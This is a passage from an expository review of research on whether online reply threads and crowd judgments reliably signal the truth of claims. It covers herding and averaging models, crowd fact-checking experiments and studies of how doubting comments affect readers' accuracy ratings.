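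The difference between rational and naive readers matters when better evidence arrives. After 20 supporting replies, each with 70% accuracy, a rational reader puts the odds that the claim is true at 3 to 1, while a naive reader puts them at about 23 million to 1. A fact that counts against the claim by 100 to 1 then leaves the rational reader about 3% sure of the claim and the naive reader more than 99.99% sure, so naive crowds lack the fragility that lets new evidence correct rational ones.

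Eyster and Rabin also show that naive crowds can go wrong where rational crowds always reach the truth. In their main model, people have evidence of widely varying strength and announce exactly how confident they are. Naive people count the early evidence repeatedly, because the second person's announcement includes the first person's evidence and the third person's includes evidence from both. By the tenth person, the first person's evidence has 256 times its proper weight, as much as that of the other nine combined. In simulations, 11% of naive crowds became completely certain of the wrong answer. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, repaired a gap in the proof that naive crowds always end up certain of some answer.

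Eyster and Rabin accept that total naivety is an extreme assumption, but some naivety seems necessary to explain threads that are both very confident and often wrong. A rational crowd that is 99% confident is right 99% of the time, so if rational cascades are often wrong, the people in them must remain unsure.

### Opinions that people average

In a cascade each person speaks once. In a long argument people come back and shift their views gradually, and averaging models are a better description of that. In the DeGroot model, the simplest of them, everybody starts with a numerical opinion and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, including their own. If W is the table of weights and x(k) the list of opinions after k rounds, then

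x(k + 1) = W x(k).

Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same opinion, which is a weighted average of the starting ones. A person's weight in that average is their social power, and it is high when influential people listen to them.

If the starting opinions are independent and person i's has variance σᵢ², the final opinion has variance Σyᵢ²σᵢ². The simple average of n people has variance Σσᵢ²/n². Discussion therefore improves on the simple average only if it gives more power to the more accurate people, and unequal influence can do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 people are equally accurate, one of them has half the social power, and the other 99 share the rest equally. Their final opinion is only as precise as the average of about four independent people. (In a common variant, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people also stay partly attached to their starting opinions, so they move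 closer together without fully agreeing.)

Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, add people who move away from what certain others say, which amounts to giving those others negative weights. They prove that if such a group reaches agreement, its final opinion is correct on average, and that hostility can make it more precise. In one example, three people have variances of 6, 1 and 1, and the pattern of friendly and hostile ties gives the least accurate person a social power of about −0.12. The variance of the group's final opinion is 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the simple average.

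Razaq and Altafini prove that if hostility instead splits the group into two camps that settle on opposite values, the average opinion misses the truth except in special cases, although its variance can still shrink. For example, suppose the true value is 10, and 100 people start with independent opinions that are correct on average and typically off by 10. Sixty are in one camp and forty in the other, and everyone averages all 100 opinions after flipping the sign of the other camp's. The camps settle near 2 and −2, typically within 1 of those values, so their positions vary less than the starting opinions did but are far from 10.

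When starting opinions are correlated, some of the best weights may be negative. Suppose one person's errors have variance 1, another's have variance 4, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The second person tends to exaggerate the first one's mistakes, so subtracting some of the second opinion removes part of the shared error. The best weights are 4/3 and −1/3, which give a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the first person alone and 2.05 for the simple average. A crowd with strongly correlated errors can therefore still be useful to somebody who knows how the errors are related, but readers of a thread rarely know this. The proofs also assume that starting opinions are correct on average, and a convincing fake breaks that assumption.

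### When doubters are keener to reply

Even if nobody copies earlier replies, the people who reply may not be typical of those who read the post. Online reviews have a similar problem. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) distinguishes self-selection, where buyers already like the product more than other people do, from under-reporting, where only people with extreme experiences write a review.

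Suppose 5% of readers doubt a true claim, 20% doubt a false one, and doubters are ten times as likely to reply as believers. Among every 100 readers of the true claim, the 5 doubters post as many replies as 50 believers would, so denials make up 50/(50 + 95), or 34%, of the replies that take a side. For the false claim, the share is 200/(200 + 80), or 71%. Treating the replies as a poll of readers would overstate doubt about the true claim almost sevenfold. The replies are still good evidence of whether a claim is true, because denials make up a much larger share of the replies to the false claim.

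Selection leaves the signal intact here because it multiplies the odds of doubt by the same factor for both kinds of claim:

(denials/supporting replies) = r × (doubters/believers),

where r is how many times as likely doubters are to reply. The odds of a denial are 4.75 times as high for the false claim as for the true one, whether r is 1 or 10. If r were 30, denials would make up 61% and 88% of the replies, so the majority would reject true and false claims alike, but the signal would survive. A hundred replies from this self-selected crowd are actually more informative than a hundred randomly chosen readers would be, since doubters are scarce in a random sample and it is their number that differs most between true and false claims.

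The number of replies may also help show whether a claim is true. If 10,000 people read each post, and 1 in 100 doubters and 1 in 1,000 believers reply, the true claim gets about 15 replies and the false one about 28.

A reader who knows r can undo the distortion by dividing the number of denials by r. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves that corrections of this kind let a long sequence of rational people learn the truth when some choices are more likely to be visible than others. They can learn it even if one type of choice is never visible, provided they know how many others have chosen. Zhao assumes that private evidence is rich enough to prevent ordinary cascades. Where people see only the totals, Zhao also assumes that a choice's chance of being visible depends only on what the choice was.

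In real threads r probably depends on the topic. Someone who doubts a claim that flatters the other political party may be eager to say so, while someone who doubts a report about a road closure may not bother. Suppose r is 10 for routine claims and 50 for divisive ones:

| Claim | Readers who doubt it | r | Denials among replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, routine | 5% | 10 | 34% |
| False, routine | 20% | 10 | 71% |
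| True, divisive | 5% | 50 | 72% |
| False, divisive | 20% | 50 | 93% |

A thread with about 70% denials could now be about a false routine claim or a true divisive one. If all the true claims in a collection were divisive and all the false ones routine, the share of denials would be almost the same for both and would no longer help tell them apart. Comparing claims only with others on similar topics would solve this, as long as r is stable within each topic.

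If r varies from thread to thread for reasons unrelated to truth, the share of denials gradually becomes a weaker guide to truth as that variation grows. Suppose every thread is large and r follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When r typically varies by a factor of 3 either way, the AUC of the share of denials is 0.84. It falls to 0.68 at a factor of 10 and to 0.59, not much better than guessing, at a factor of 100. More replies don't help, because they make the estimate of the share of denials more precise but don't show how much of that share comes from doubt and how much from eagerness to reply.

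Even small mistakes about who stays silent can keep people from learning the truth. Zhao proves that for any margin of error, however small, there are cases in which people who misjudge the visibility rule by less than that margin never reliably learn the truth, though they would have if they had known the rule exactly. In the proof, when a choice is missing, people are certain that somebody chose the less visible option, but occasionally somebody chose the other option and it failed to appear. A reader makes a similar mistake by assuming that anyone who knew a claim was false would have said so.

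## Experiments: people asked separately to judge claims

A researcher can remove copying and self-selection by recruiting people, telling them which claims to judge, and keeping their answers private. Such experiments measure how well ordinary people's judgments distinguish true claims from false ones under favourable conditions. If a crowd couldn't tell them apart under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect better from the votes in a thread.

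### Headlines that Facebook flagged

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, started with 796 articles that Facebook supplied. The company's software had favoured articles that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be false or misleading. The researchers dropped those with dead links or with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, and drew 207 of the rest at random. They paid 1,128 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge 20 articles each from the headline and opening sentence. Half also saw the publisher's web address. Participants spent about 36 seconds on each article, while three professional fact-checkers read all 207 in full and researched them online.

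Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, including how accurate, trustworthy and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score. They then simulated crowds of 2 to 26 people, half of them preferring the Democratic Party and half the Republican, and correlated each crowd's average score with the fact-checkers' average. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

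Crowds of 8 who saw the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58, and crowds of 22 reached 0.66. Without the publisher, crowds of 12 reached 0.57. These figures are close to the average correlation between the fact-checkers' own scores, which was only 0.62. When the fact-checkers sorted the articles into categories such as true, misleading and false, all three chose the same category for 49% of articles, two of the three agreed on another 42%, and each chose a different category for the remaining 9%.

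Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, politically balanced crowd can match professionals. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that this comparison favours the crowd. The crowd was compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one of them, while each fact-checker was compared with another individual. If the fact-checkers' scores were equally spread out, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average would correlate at only about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, below the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. In the like-for-like figures in an appendix to Allen and colleagues' paper, the crowd does slightly worse than one fact-checker.

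The AUC measures more directly how well a crowd's judgments separate true claims from the rest. An article counted as true if that was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. Crowds of 26 had an AUC of 0.86 when shown the publisher's name and 0.83 without it. Larger crowds would hardly have helped, since the AUC had levelled off by that size. If the scores of true articles and other articles follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 means that about 78% of true articles and 22% of the others score above the midpoint between the two curves. A score above the midpoint then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would raise the probability that an article is true from 50% to 78%.

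The crowd did better on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous (an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92) than on those where they disagreed (0.74 to 0.78). Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. Yet crowds of 26 made up only of such people were not significantly better than mixed ones. The main benefit of choosing them was that about half as many people were enough to agree with the fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

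### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Moderating with the Mob*. Each day an algorithm picked the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, one leaning left, one leaning right and one with no clear leaning. About 90 Americans and six fact-checkers judged each full article within 72 hours of its publication, often before any fact-checking organisation had looked at it. This produced 12,883 judgments of 135 articles.

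Sanderson and Tucker, two of the researchers, report that the most common answer in a randomly chosen crowd matched the fact-checkers' most common answer less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Restricting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised its rate only to 64%. The best machine-learning models that took the crowd's answers as input reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that fact-checkers reached on the same articles.

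Part of the gap may be chance. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with 135 articles, a method that is right 65% of the time could easily score 8 points higher or lower. If we treat the crowd's score and the fact-checker's score as independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. Both groups judged the same articles, so the real margin is probably somewhat smaller. The crowd also had to match the majority of all six fact-checkers, while a single fact-checker had to match the noisier majority of the other five. That probably made the fact-checker look worse than a fair test would, but the rule for breaking ties may have had the opposite effect.

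To test the effect of article choice, Resnick and colleagues had new people judge 368 articles from both experiments. In each of three conditions, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading each article was. Raters in the first condition only read the article, those in the second also had to search for evidence before rating, and those in the third reviewed links that the searchers had found. Four journalists rated the same articles after searching for evidence. The researchers scored each panel, whether of lay raters or journalists, by how well its average rating predicted that of one journalist outside the panel.

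| What the lay raters did | Correlation of one lay rater with one journalist | Lay raters needed to match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 0.46 | 7.7 | over 54 | over 54 |
| Searched for evidence | 0.52 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Reviewed others' links | 0.52 | 3.8 | 13.6 | over 54 |

The journalists' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with one another on the 98 articles from low-quality sites, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (2021), compared with 0.65 across all the articles. Lay raters also did worse on these articles, but panels of 19 or more still outperformed three journalists. The choice of articles therefore probably explains why absolute scores were low in the experiment by Godel and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why their crowd lost to the fact-checkers,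 who judged the same articles.

Timing could explain that, but the evidence is mixed. Rushing seems to matter. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, a smartphone experiment, people with only seven seconds to read a headline rated false news as more accurate than people without a limit did, but the limit didn't change ratings of true news. People in the Godel experiment weren't rushed, since they had at least a day to answer. That experiment differed in using new stories, while Resnick and colleagues collected ratings weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up corrections that did not exist in the first three days.

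Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested some of these design choices directly in *An Ecologically and Externally Valid Approach to Assessing Belief in Popular Misinformation*. Their comparison suggests that people may believe false stories more when they judge them months later, which counts against freshness as the main explanation. They also found that people believed false stories less when they saw only the headline and lede than when they read the full article, so Allen's crowd may have benefited from seeing less. But these comparisons concern belief in false stories, and a crowd signal depends on the difference between how much people believe true stories and false ones. When compared with journalists, the raters who read full articles for Resnick and colleagues did slightly better than Allen's headline readers, which suggests that reading the full article may help.

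The small sample and the differences in scoring seem to explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. A claim's age probably matters most for crowds that search for evidence, because there may be little to find on the first day.

The comparison between searching and reviewing links is also a rare experimental test of independence. People who reviewed shared links agreed with one another more than the searchers did, and individually they predicted a journalist's rating about as well. Yet panels of five or more searchers nearly always predicted the rating better than equally large panels of link reviewers. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links caused people to make the same mistakes, as the theory of correlated errors predicts. However, only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the entry test, compared with 39% of those assigned to review links, so the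 searchers may have been more diligent to begin with.

### Fact-checkers as the measure of truth

All these scores measure agreement with professionals, which is not quite the same as being right. The professionals also disagree with each other, which limits how well any crowd can score. If two fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, even the average of an unlimited number of similar fact-checkers would correlate at only about 0.79 (the square root of 0.62) with any one of them. A crowd's correlation of 0.57 with one fact-checker should therefore be compared with 0.79 rather than 1. Allen and colleagues also cite disagreement among fact-checkers other than the three they hired. A comparison of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact found a correlation of 0.66, and another study of well-known fact-checkers found agreement as low as 0.47.

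Shared bias is harder to detect. Resnick and colleagues describe a person's rating of an article as the sum of the truth, an offset common to that person's group, and individual noise. Averaging more people reduces the noise but not the offset. Among raters who searched for evidence, it took about two liberals but five or six conservatives to match one journalist. The ratings don't show whether liberals were better informed or the journalists shared their bias, because raters who make the same mistake as the journalists are scored as correct.

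How accurate a crowd appears could also depend on which experts researchers compare it with. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on the crowd-written fact-checks on X, cites a 2020 study by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowd ratings of credibility agreed more closely with those of journalism experts than with those of science experts.

### General-knowledge claims with known answers

Researchers can avoid the benchmark problem by using claims they already know to be true or false. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to rate how probable it was by clicking on a bar from 0 to 1. They gave 451,200 ratings over six sessions.

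A single person was right about 62% of the time. The majority vote approached 70% with ten or more people. By the jury theorem, the majority of 101 independent people who were each 62% accurate on every claim would be right about 99% of the time. The actual votes probably fell short of this because some claims mislead most people.

Averaging people's stated probabilities recovered some of the lost information, raising accuracy to about 73% with 10 people and 75% with 100. Averaging the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), raised it to about 77% with 50 or more people. Log-odds give extra weight to people who are nearly certain. If one person gives a claim a 99% chance of being true and two others give it 25%, the majority rejects the claim and the plain average is just under 50%, but the log-odds average corresponds to 69%. Since this extra weight improved accuracy, people who expressed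 near-certainty must usually have had some reason for it.

Participants were overconfident on average, and some were much more accurate than others. Stinson and colleagues used claims with known answers to measure how accurate each person's ratings were, such as how often claims they rated at 80% were true. Correcting each person's ratings individually significantly improved the accuracy of crowds of 3 to 50, but applying the same correction to everyone did not. The researchers got similar results without known answers by using a statistical model that estimates the truth of the claims and the raters' habits together.

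If true and false claims are judged equally well, a verdict of "true" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 from one person, 2.3 from the majority and 3.3 from the log-odds average. Adding everyone's log-odds, which would be right if people were independent and well calibrated, made the crowd highly overconfident, while averaging them made it underconfident. Both results fit a crowd whose members share some but not all of their evidence, so the best estimate would divide the sum by something like the effective number of raters.

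### Political claims

Political claims are a harder test, partly because the experts agree less. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.56 on the 109 political articles and 0.69 on the other 98. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on both sets. Resnick and colleagues, using the same political articles, found that about 15 people could match two journalists, but even 54 could not match three. They had too few articles to be sure that crowds do worse on politics.

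In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024) had 2,030 Americans each rate the accuracy of 20 tweets from a pool of 5,513 about the pandemic, many of them political. Each tweet got an average of 7.7 ratings, too few to represent the country, so the researchers fitted a statistical model of how ratings depend on the tweet and on the rater's sex, age, state and party. They used the model to predict how each type of person would rate every tweet, then weighted the predictions by each type's share of the population.

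The scores from this synthetic crowd correlated at 0.74 with the plain average of the real ratings, so the modelling changed the scores noticeably. The researchers compared the crowds only with one another, not with fact-checkers or any other record of the truth, so we don't know whether the modelling made the scores more accurate.

Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings correlated at −0.04, which t'Serstevens and colleagues call "a chilling finding". The figure may overstate the partisan divide, because each group gave only three or four ratings per tweet, which made the averages extremely noisy. Men's and women's average ratings correlated at only 0.13, and those of younger and older people at 0.09. A correlation of 0.13 between groups of that size implies that any two individuals' ratings correlate at about 0.04. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, where people read whole articles,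 that figure was about 0.42. Liberals' and conservatives' ratings in that study, averaged in groups of 18, correlated at 0.69 on political articles, and at 0.81 after participants searched for evidence.

Some of the partisan disagreement is real, though. Democrats' and Republicans' ratings differed systematically by topic. On average, Democrats rated one tweet about crime, inflation and the border 1.67 out of 4, while Republicans rated it 4. Many of the tweets also mixed facts with opinions, which may be why people agreed so little about their accuracy.

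*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 experimental papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They doubted news that went against their politics, but the analysis found no evidence that they were worse at telling true from false in such news. Ratings can therefore still separate true claims from false ones if a reader compares claims with the same political slant. However, the size of the gap may overstate how well real crowds judge news. Allen and colleagues note that researchers picked the articles in most earlier experiments, and their own method worked substantially better on one such set than on Facebook's articles.

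### What recruited crowds leave out

Researchers chose who judged each claim in these experiments, and nearly everyone gave a judgment. Fewer than 3% of the ratings that Resnick and colleagues collected were "not enough information". In a thread, most readers stay silent and most replies don't take a side. The experiments therefore can't show whether the people who would have replied are more accurate than the rest, or whether they are more inclined to reply to false claims than to true ones.

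Recruitment also let the researchers balance the crowd politically, which a thread doesn't do. Among the people who only read the articles, about 8 from a mixed group could match one journalist, while 18 conservatives could not. Allen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to systems in which people choose what to rate, partly because organised groups could flood such systems. Their experiment also doesn't test real comments. Real comments did help decide which articles the crowd saw, because Facebook's software had used comments expressing disbelief as one sign that an article might be false.

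Participants also didn't see each other's verdicts. The link reviewers saw evidence that other people had chosen, but not how those people had rated the article. Even so, large panels seem to have been somewhat less accurate when members shared links than when they searched separately. People replying in a thread can see others' links and verdicts, and often how many likes each one has.

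## Experiments: what visible opinions do to judgment

To measure how visible opinions affect judgment, several researchers have given people the same questions with and without sight of other people's answers.

### Estimates that people can revise

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. For two questions they saw nobody else's answers, for two they saw the group's average from the round before, and for two they saw every member's earlier answers. The researchers paid them for being close to the truth, not for agreeing with the others.

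Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. The true number of murders was 198, but the average first guess was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged each group by its geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less weight because it averages the logarithms of the guesses. The geometric mean for the murders was 174.

When students could see other answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The two quantities are linked by an identity:

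collective error + diversity = average individual error.

On the logarithmic scale, collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, diversity is the variance of the answers, and individual error is the squared distance between a person's answer and the truth. If diversity falls and collective error stays the same, individual error must fall. Seeing other answers therefore made the typical student more accurate, but it made the group's average little more informative to an outsider.

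Seeing other answers also made the group look more reliable than it was. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's 12 answers and scored the group from 0, if the truth lay outside their range, to 6, if it lay in the middle. Groups that saw other answers scored about one point lower than groups that didn't, but their members became more confident.

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more favourable result. People in groups of 40 estimated things from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone, then had two chances to revise. In 26 groups, people revised after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in a network. Everyone had four neighbours in 13 of these groups. The other 13 formed a star, in which one central person was the only neighbour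 of the other 39. People in eight control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

| Group | Error of the average before | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central person pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central person pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the first answers. The error fell in 12 of the 13 groups in which each person had four neighbours. In the star networks, the result depended on the central person's first answer, which pulled the group towards the truth in 30 of 57 estimates and away from it in the other 27. Picking a better central person in advance would have been hard, because people who were accurate on one question were hardly more accurate than others on the next (correlation about 0.04).

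The groups without a centre improved partly because the less accurate people changed their answers more. Becker and colleagues found this even when they compared people whose neighbours disagreed with them equally. Accurate people held on to their answers and so had more influence on the final average. In the DeGroot model, discussion can beat a simple average only if accurate people have this extra influence.

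### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes the result of Lorenz and colleagues as surprising because earlier researchers had found that feedback about other people's answers improved accuracy. But the result differs less from Becker's than it seems to. Becker's groups reduced their error by only about 11%, and the error in Lorenz's groups also fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Some of the statistical tests supported that decline. With 24 group answers per condition, Lorenz and colleagues could easily have missed a gain as small as Becker's.

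The starting guesses probably matter more than the shape of the network, which doesn't explain the difference because Lorenz's groups had no central person either. The students saw an ordinary average, which a few huge guesses had pulled far above the typical guess. Since the typical guess was too low, moving towards that average brought it closer to the truth. If the typical guess had been too high, the same movement would have made it less accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on the network and the starting guesses together.

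In both experiments, visible answers made a group's range misleadingly narrow. In Becker's groups with four neighbours each, the standard deviation of the answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55, much faster than the error did. At first the truth was typically about 0.7 standard deviations from the group's average, and by the end it was about 1.1. Someone who saw only the final answers would have had a slightly better estimate but a worse sense of how accurate it was.

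### Answers given one after another

In both experiments, participants answered alone before seeing other people's answers. Social-media threads don't have this first step, so an early mistake can influence people who have never formed their own view.

Anderson and Holt tested the theory of cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then publicly predicted which urn it came from, knowing the earlier predictions. Participants earned money for correct predictions. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early predictions leaned one way.

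In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt asked groups of 10 to 14 people 30 questions on geometry, art, history and similar subjects, each with two options. In half the groups, people answered in turn and could see the earlier answers.

On 25 of the questions, most people who answered alone were right. On these questions, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when group members answered separately, and in 160 of 200 when they saw earlier answers. The separate groups did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other. Yet *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, the EUI, reports that seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate on average.

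Copying can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate, because it concentrates the mistakes in a few groups. When people answer separately, most groups contain some wrong answers, but the right ones outvote them. Many groups whose members copy each other end up almost entirely right, but a few end up almost entirely wrong.

Copying seems to have helped on the other five questions, which misled most people. The majority was right in 14 of 40 cases when people answered separately and in 23 of 40 when they saw earlier answers, though that difference could be due to chance. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few correct early answers may have led people who answered later to notice something they would have missed.

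Over all 30 questions, the majority was right 80% of the time when people answered separately and 76% when they saw others' answers. If both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, a majority for one of them has a likelihood ratio of about 4.1 with separate answers and 3.2 with visible ones. This loss is modest, and it depends on the mix of questions. Copying would reduce accuracy more in a set with no misleading questions, and might not reduce it at all in a set with many.

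Frey and van de Rijt also tested groups of 100 people online. On easy questions, later people eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, if the first few people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers. Yet on questions that most people got wrong when answering alone, the majority was right 30% of the time when people could copy others' answers and only 9% of the time when they couldn't.

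People also copied more as the number of earlier answers grew. Among the first 50 people in these groups, someone who saw only right answers had about 11 times the odds of answering correctly as someone who saw only wrong ones. Among the last 50, the odds were about 42 times as high. By then many of the earlier answers were copies, so the larger count didn't justify as much added trust as independent answers would have.

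In Frey and van de Rijt's model, a wrong majority can last indefinitely if influence is strong enough. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own, and that seeing unanimous earlier answers, rather than an even split, multiplies their odds of giving the same answer by 12. A long sequence then settles at about 93% right answers, however it began. If the factor is 55, the sequence can settle at either 99% or 4%, depending on the early answers. The average influence in the second half of the large groups corresponds to a factor of only about 6.5. Some of the wrong majorities might therefore have disappeared in a longer sequence, although people varied widely in how much they copied.

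### A random first vote

Early opinions in a real thread may be popular because they are good, so later agreement doesn't prove that anyone copied. To separate the effects of quality and copying, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran an experiment, published in 2013, on a live news site where users vote on one another's comments. They gave randomly chosen comments a single up-vote or down-vote as soon as the comments were posted. The experiment covered about 101,000 comments, most of which they left alone for comparison.

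One artificial up-vote on a comment made the next reader 32% more likely to up-vote it and raised its final score by 25% on average. An artificial down-vote had no such lasting effect because other users voted the comment back up. A comment's final score therefore depended partly on chance, which mainly raised scores.

If the same holds elsewhere, a high score is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, while a low score has stayed low despite other users' attempts to correct it. The effect also varied by topic. Users were voting on comments, not judging whether a news report was true, so the 25% figure can't simply be applied to the share of replies that support a claim.

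### Comments that doubt a post

Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of the Crowd*, tested the kind of comment people find under news posts. They showed 6,621 people in Britain, Italy and Germany nine posts each, some true and some false, on subjects such as Covid, climate change and 5G. Each post appeared either without comments or with at least one comment that disputed it. Many of the disputing comments gave no reason ("Well, this is a blatant lie"), and they usually appeared beside a comment that accepted the post.

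The researchers put such comments under true posts as well, where they call them miscorrections. Participants rated each post's accuracy from 1 to 4. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* (2024), an earlier article on the same experiments, gives the change in that rating compared with posts that had no comments:

| Doubting comments shown | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: one, with few likes | −0.10 | −0.05* |
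| Britain: one, with many likes | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Britain: one, with many likes and a link | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Italy: one | −0.03* | −0.08 |
| Italy: several | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Italy: one, with a link | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Germany: one | −0.10 | not tested |
| Germany: several | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Germany: several, with a link | −0.16 | −0.13 |

*Not statistically significant.

The average drop was 0.11 points for both false and true posts, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Participants also said they were less likely to like or share posts that drew doubts. Stöckel and colleagues count 25 significant effects on false posts out of 29 tested, but the tables in the 2024 article list 23 out of 27. The effects were mostly similar whether or not a false post fit the participant's existing opinions.

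Participants therefore didn't distinguish sound doubts from unsound ones. They had little chance to, because the researchers chose which posts received doubting comments, and those comments often contained nothing to check. In a real thread, it could still be sensible to believe a claim less after any doubt, if false claims attract more doubts than true ones.

In the experiment by Vithanage and colleagues, a denial was slightly stronger evidence than a supporting reply, so a reader who is 50% confident in a claim should drop to about 45% after seeing one of each. Participants who saw the weakest version of the doubt dropped by about 2 percentage points, if we treat the four-point scale as running evenly from 0% to 100%. Two denials and one supporting reply should lower the same reader's confidence to 21% if the three people judged independently, but participants who saw several doubting comments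 dropped by only about 4 points.

### Why more doubters made little difference

Stöckel and colleagues conclude that the presence of a doubt matters more than the number of comments or likes behind it, because they found no consistent, significant difference between the versions. But their estimates are compatible with numbers having some effect. In all five comparisons where only the number of likes or doubting comments changed, the drop was larger when the number was larger, and the average drop rose from 0.07 to 0.14. In Italy, the margins of error for one comment and for several under false posts don't overlap. Readers probably respond to the size of the crowd, but far less than they should if each comment were independent evidence.

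Links had no consistent effect. Those under false posts led to a fact-checking site, and those under true posts led to a site that seemed to support doubts about the post. In Italy, a link appeared to strengthen doubt about false posts but not about true ones.

The likes may have failed partly because people barely noticed them. Asked to rate a comment's support from other users on a scale from 1 to 5, people gave it an average of 2.77 when it had ten likes and 3.02 when it had 184.

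The explanation that Stöckel and colleagues favour is recency. People skim, so the last thing they read has the most influence, and comments come after the post. They arrive at this mainly by ruling out alternatives:

- If readers were weighing credibility, a link should have strengthened the doubt.
- If they wanted to conform, people who scored high on susceptibility to social influence should have reacted most. In Britain and in parts of the Italian data they reacted least, and in Germany the score made no difference.
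- If they were thinking the comments through, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking should have reacted more, and they did not consistently do so.

This is suggestive, but the researchers never changed the order of post and comments, which would have tested recency directly. They also discuss Anspach and Carlson's 2020 proposal that when a comment contradicts a post, readers find both less credible, which fits the results about equally well. A third possibility is that readers assume later commenters are repeating earlier ones. They would then be right to discount the extra comments, unlike the naive crowds in Eyster and Rabin's model, who mistakenly count every copy as new evidence.

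A well-known source's logo did not protect true posts from the effect of doubting comments. Some German participants saw true posts with the logo of a news outlet, such as the television news programme *tagesschau*, and several doubting comments underneath. They rated these posts 0.10 points lower than other participants rated the same posts without a logo or comments. Because the comparison posts had no logo, the comments must have lowered ratings by more than 0.10 points if the logo alone made people more trusting.

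Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) found corrections less effective in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. In March 2021 they showed Facebook posts about Covid to 3,000 people in Britain, Brazil and India. A short correction lowered belief in false posts by 0.01 points in Britain and 0.08 in each of the other countries. Corrections with a link to a fact-check lowered it by 0.07 points in Britain, 0.10 in Brazil and 0.16 in India, and only the drop in India was statistically significant.

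The two groups of researchers report fairly close numbers, although they describe their findings very differently. Altay and colleagues found average drops of 0.06 without a link and 0.11 with one, also on a four-point scale. They had fewer participants, and each participant saw only one version of the experiment, so effects of this size were harder to detect. The British participants also hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so their belief had little room to fall. As in the larger experiment, links made no significant difference when the researchers pooled the three countries.

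### How much independence a visible comment costs

The participants in these comment experiments only read and rated, so nobody measured what they would have written. We can still roughly estimate how much one comment would make later replies depend on each other. Suppose each later replier is 4 percentage points less likely to support the claim when the top reply denies it than when the top reply supports it, and nothing else in the thread influences anyone. The correlation would then be about 0.04 between the top reply and each later one, and only about 0.002 between any two later replies. By the formula for the variance of an average, 100 replies would still be worth about 81 independent ones.

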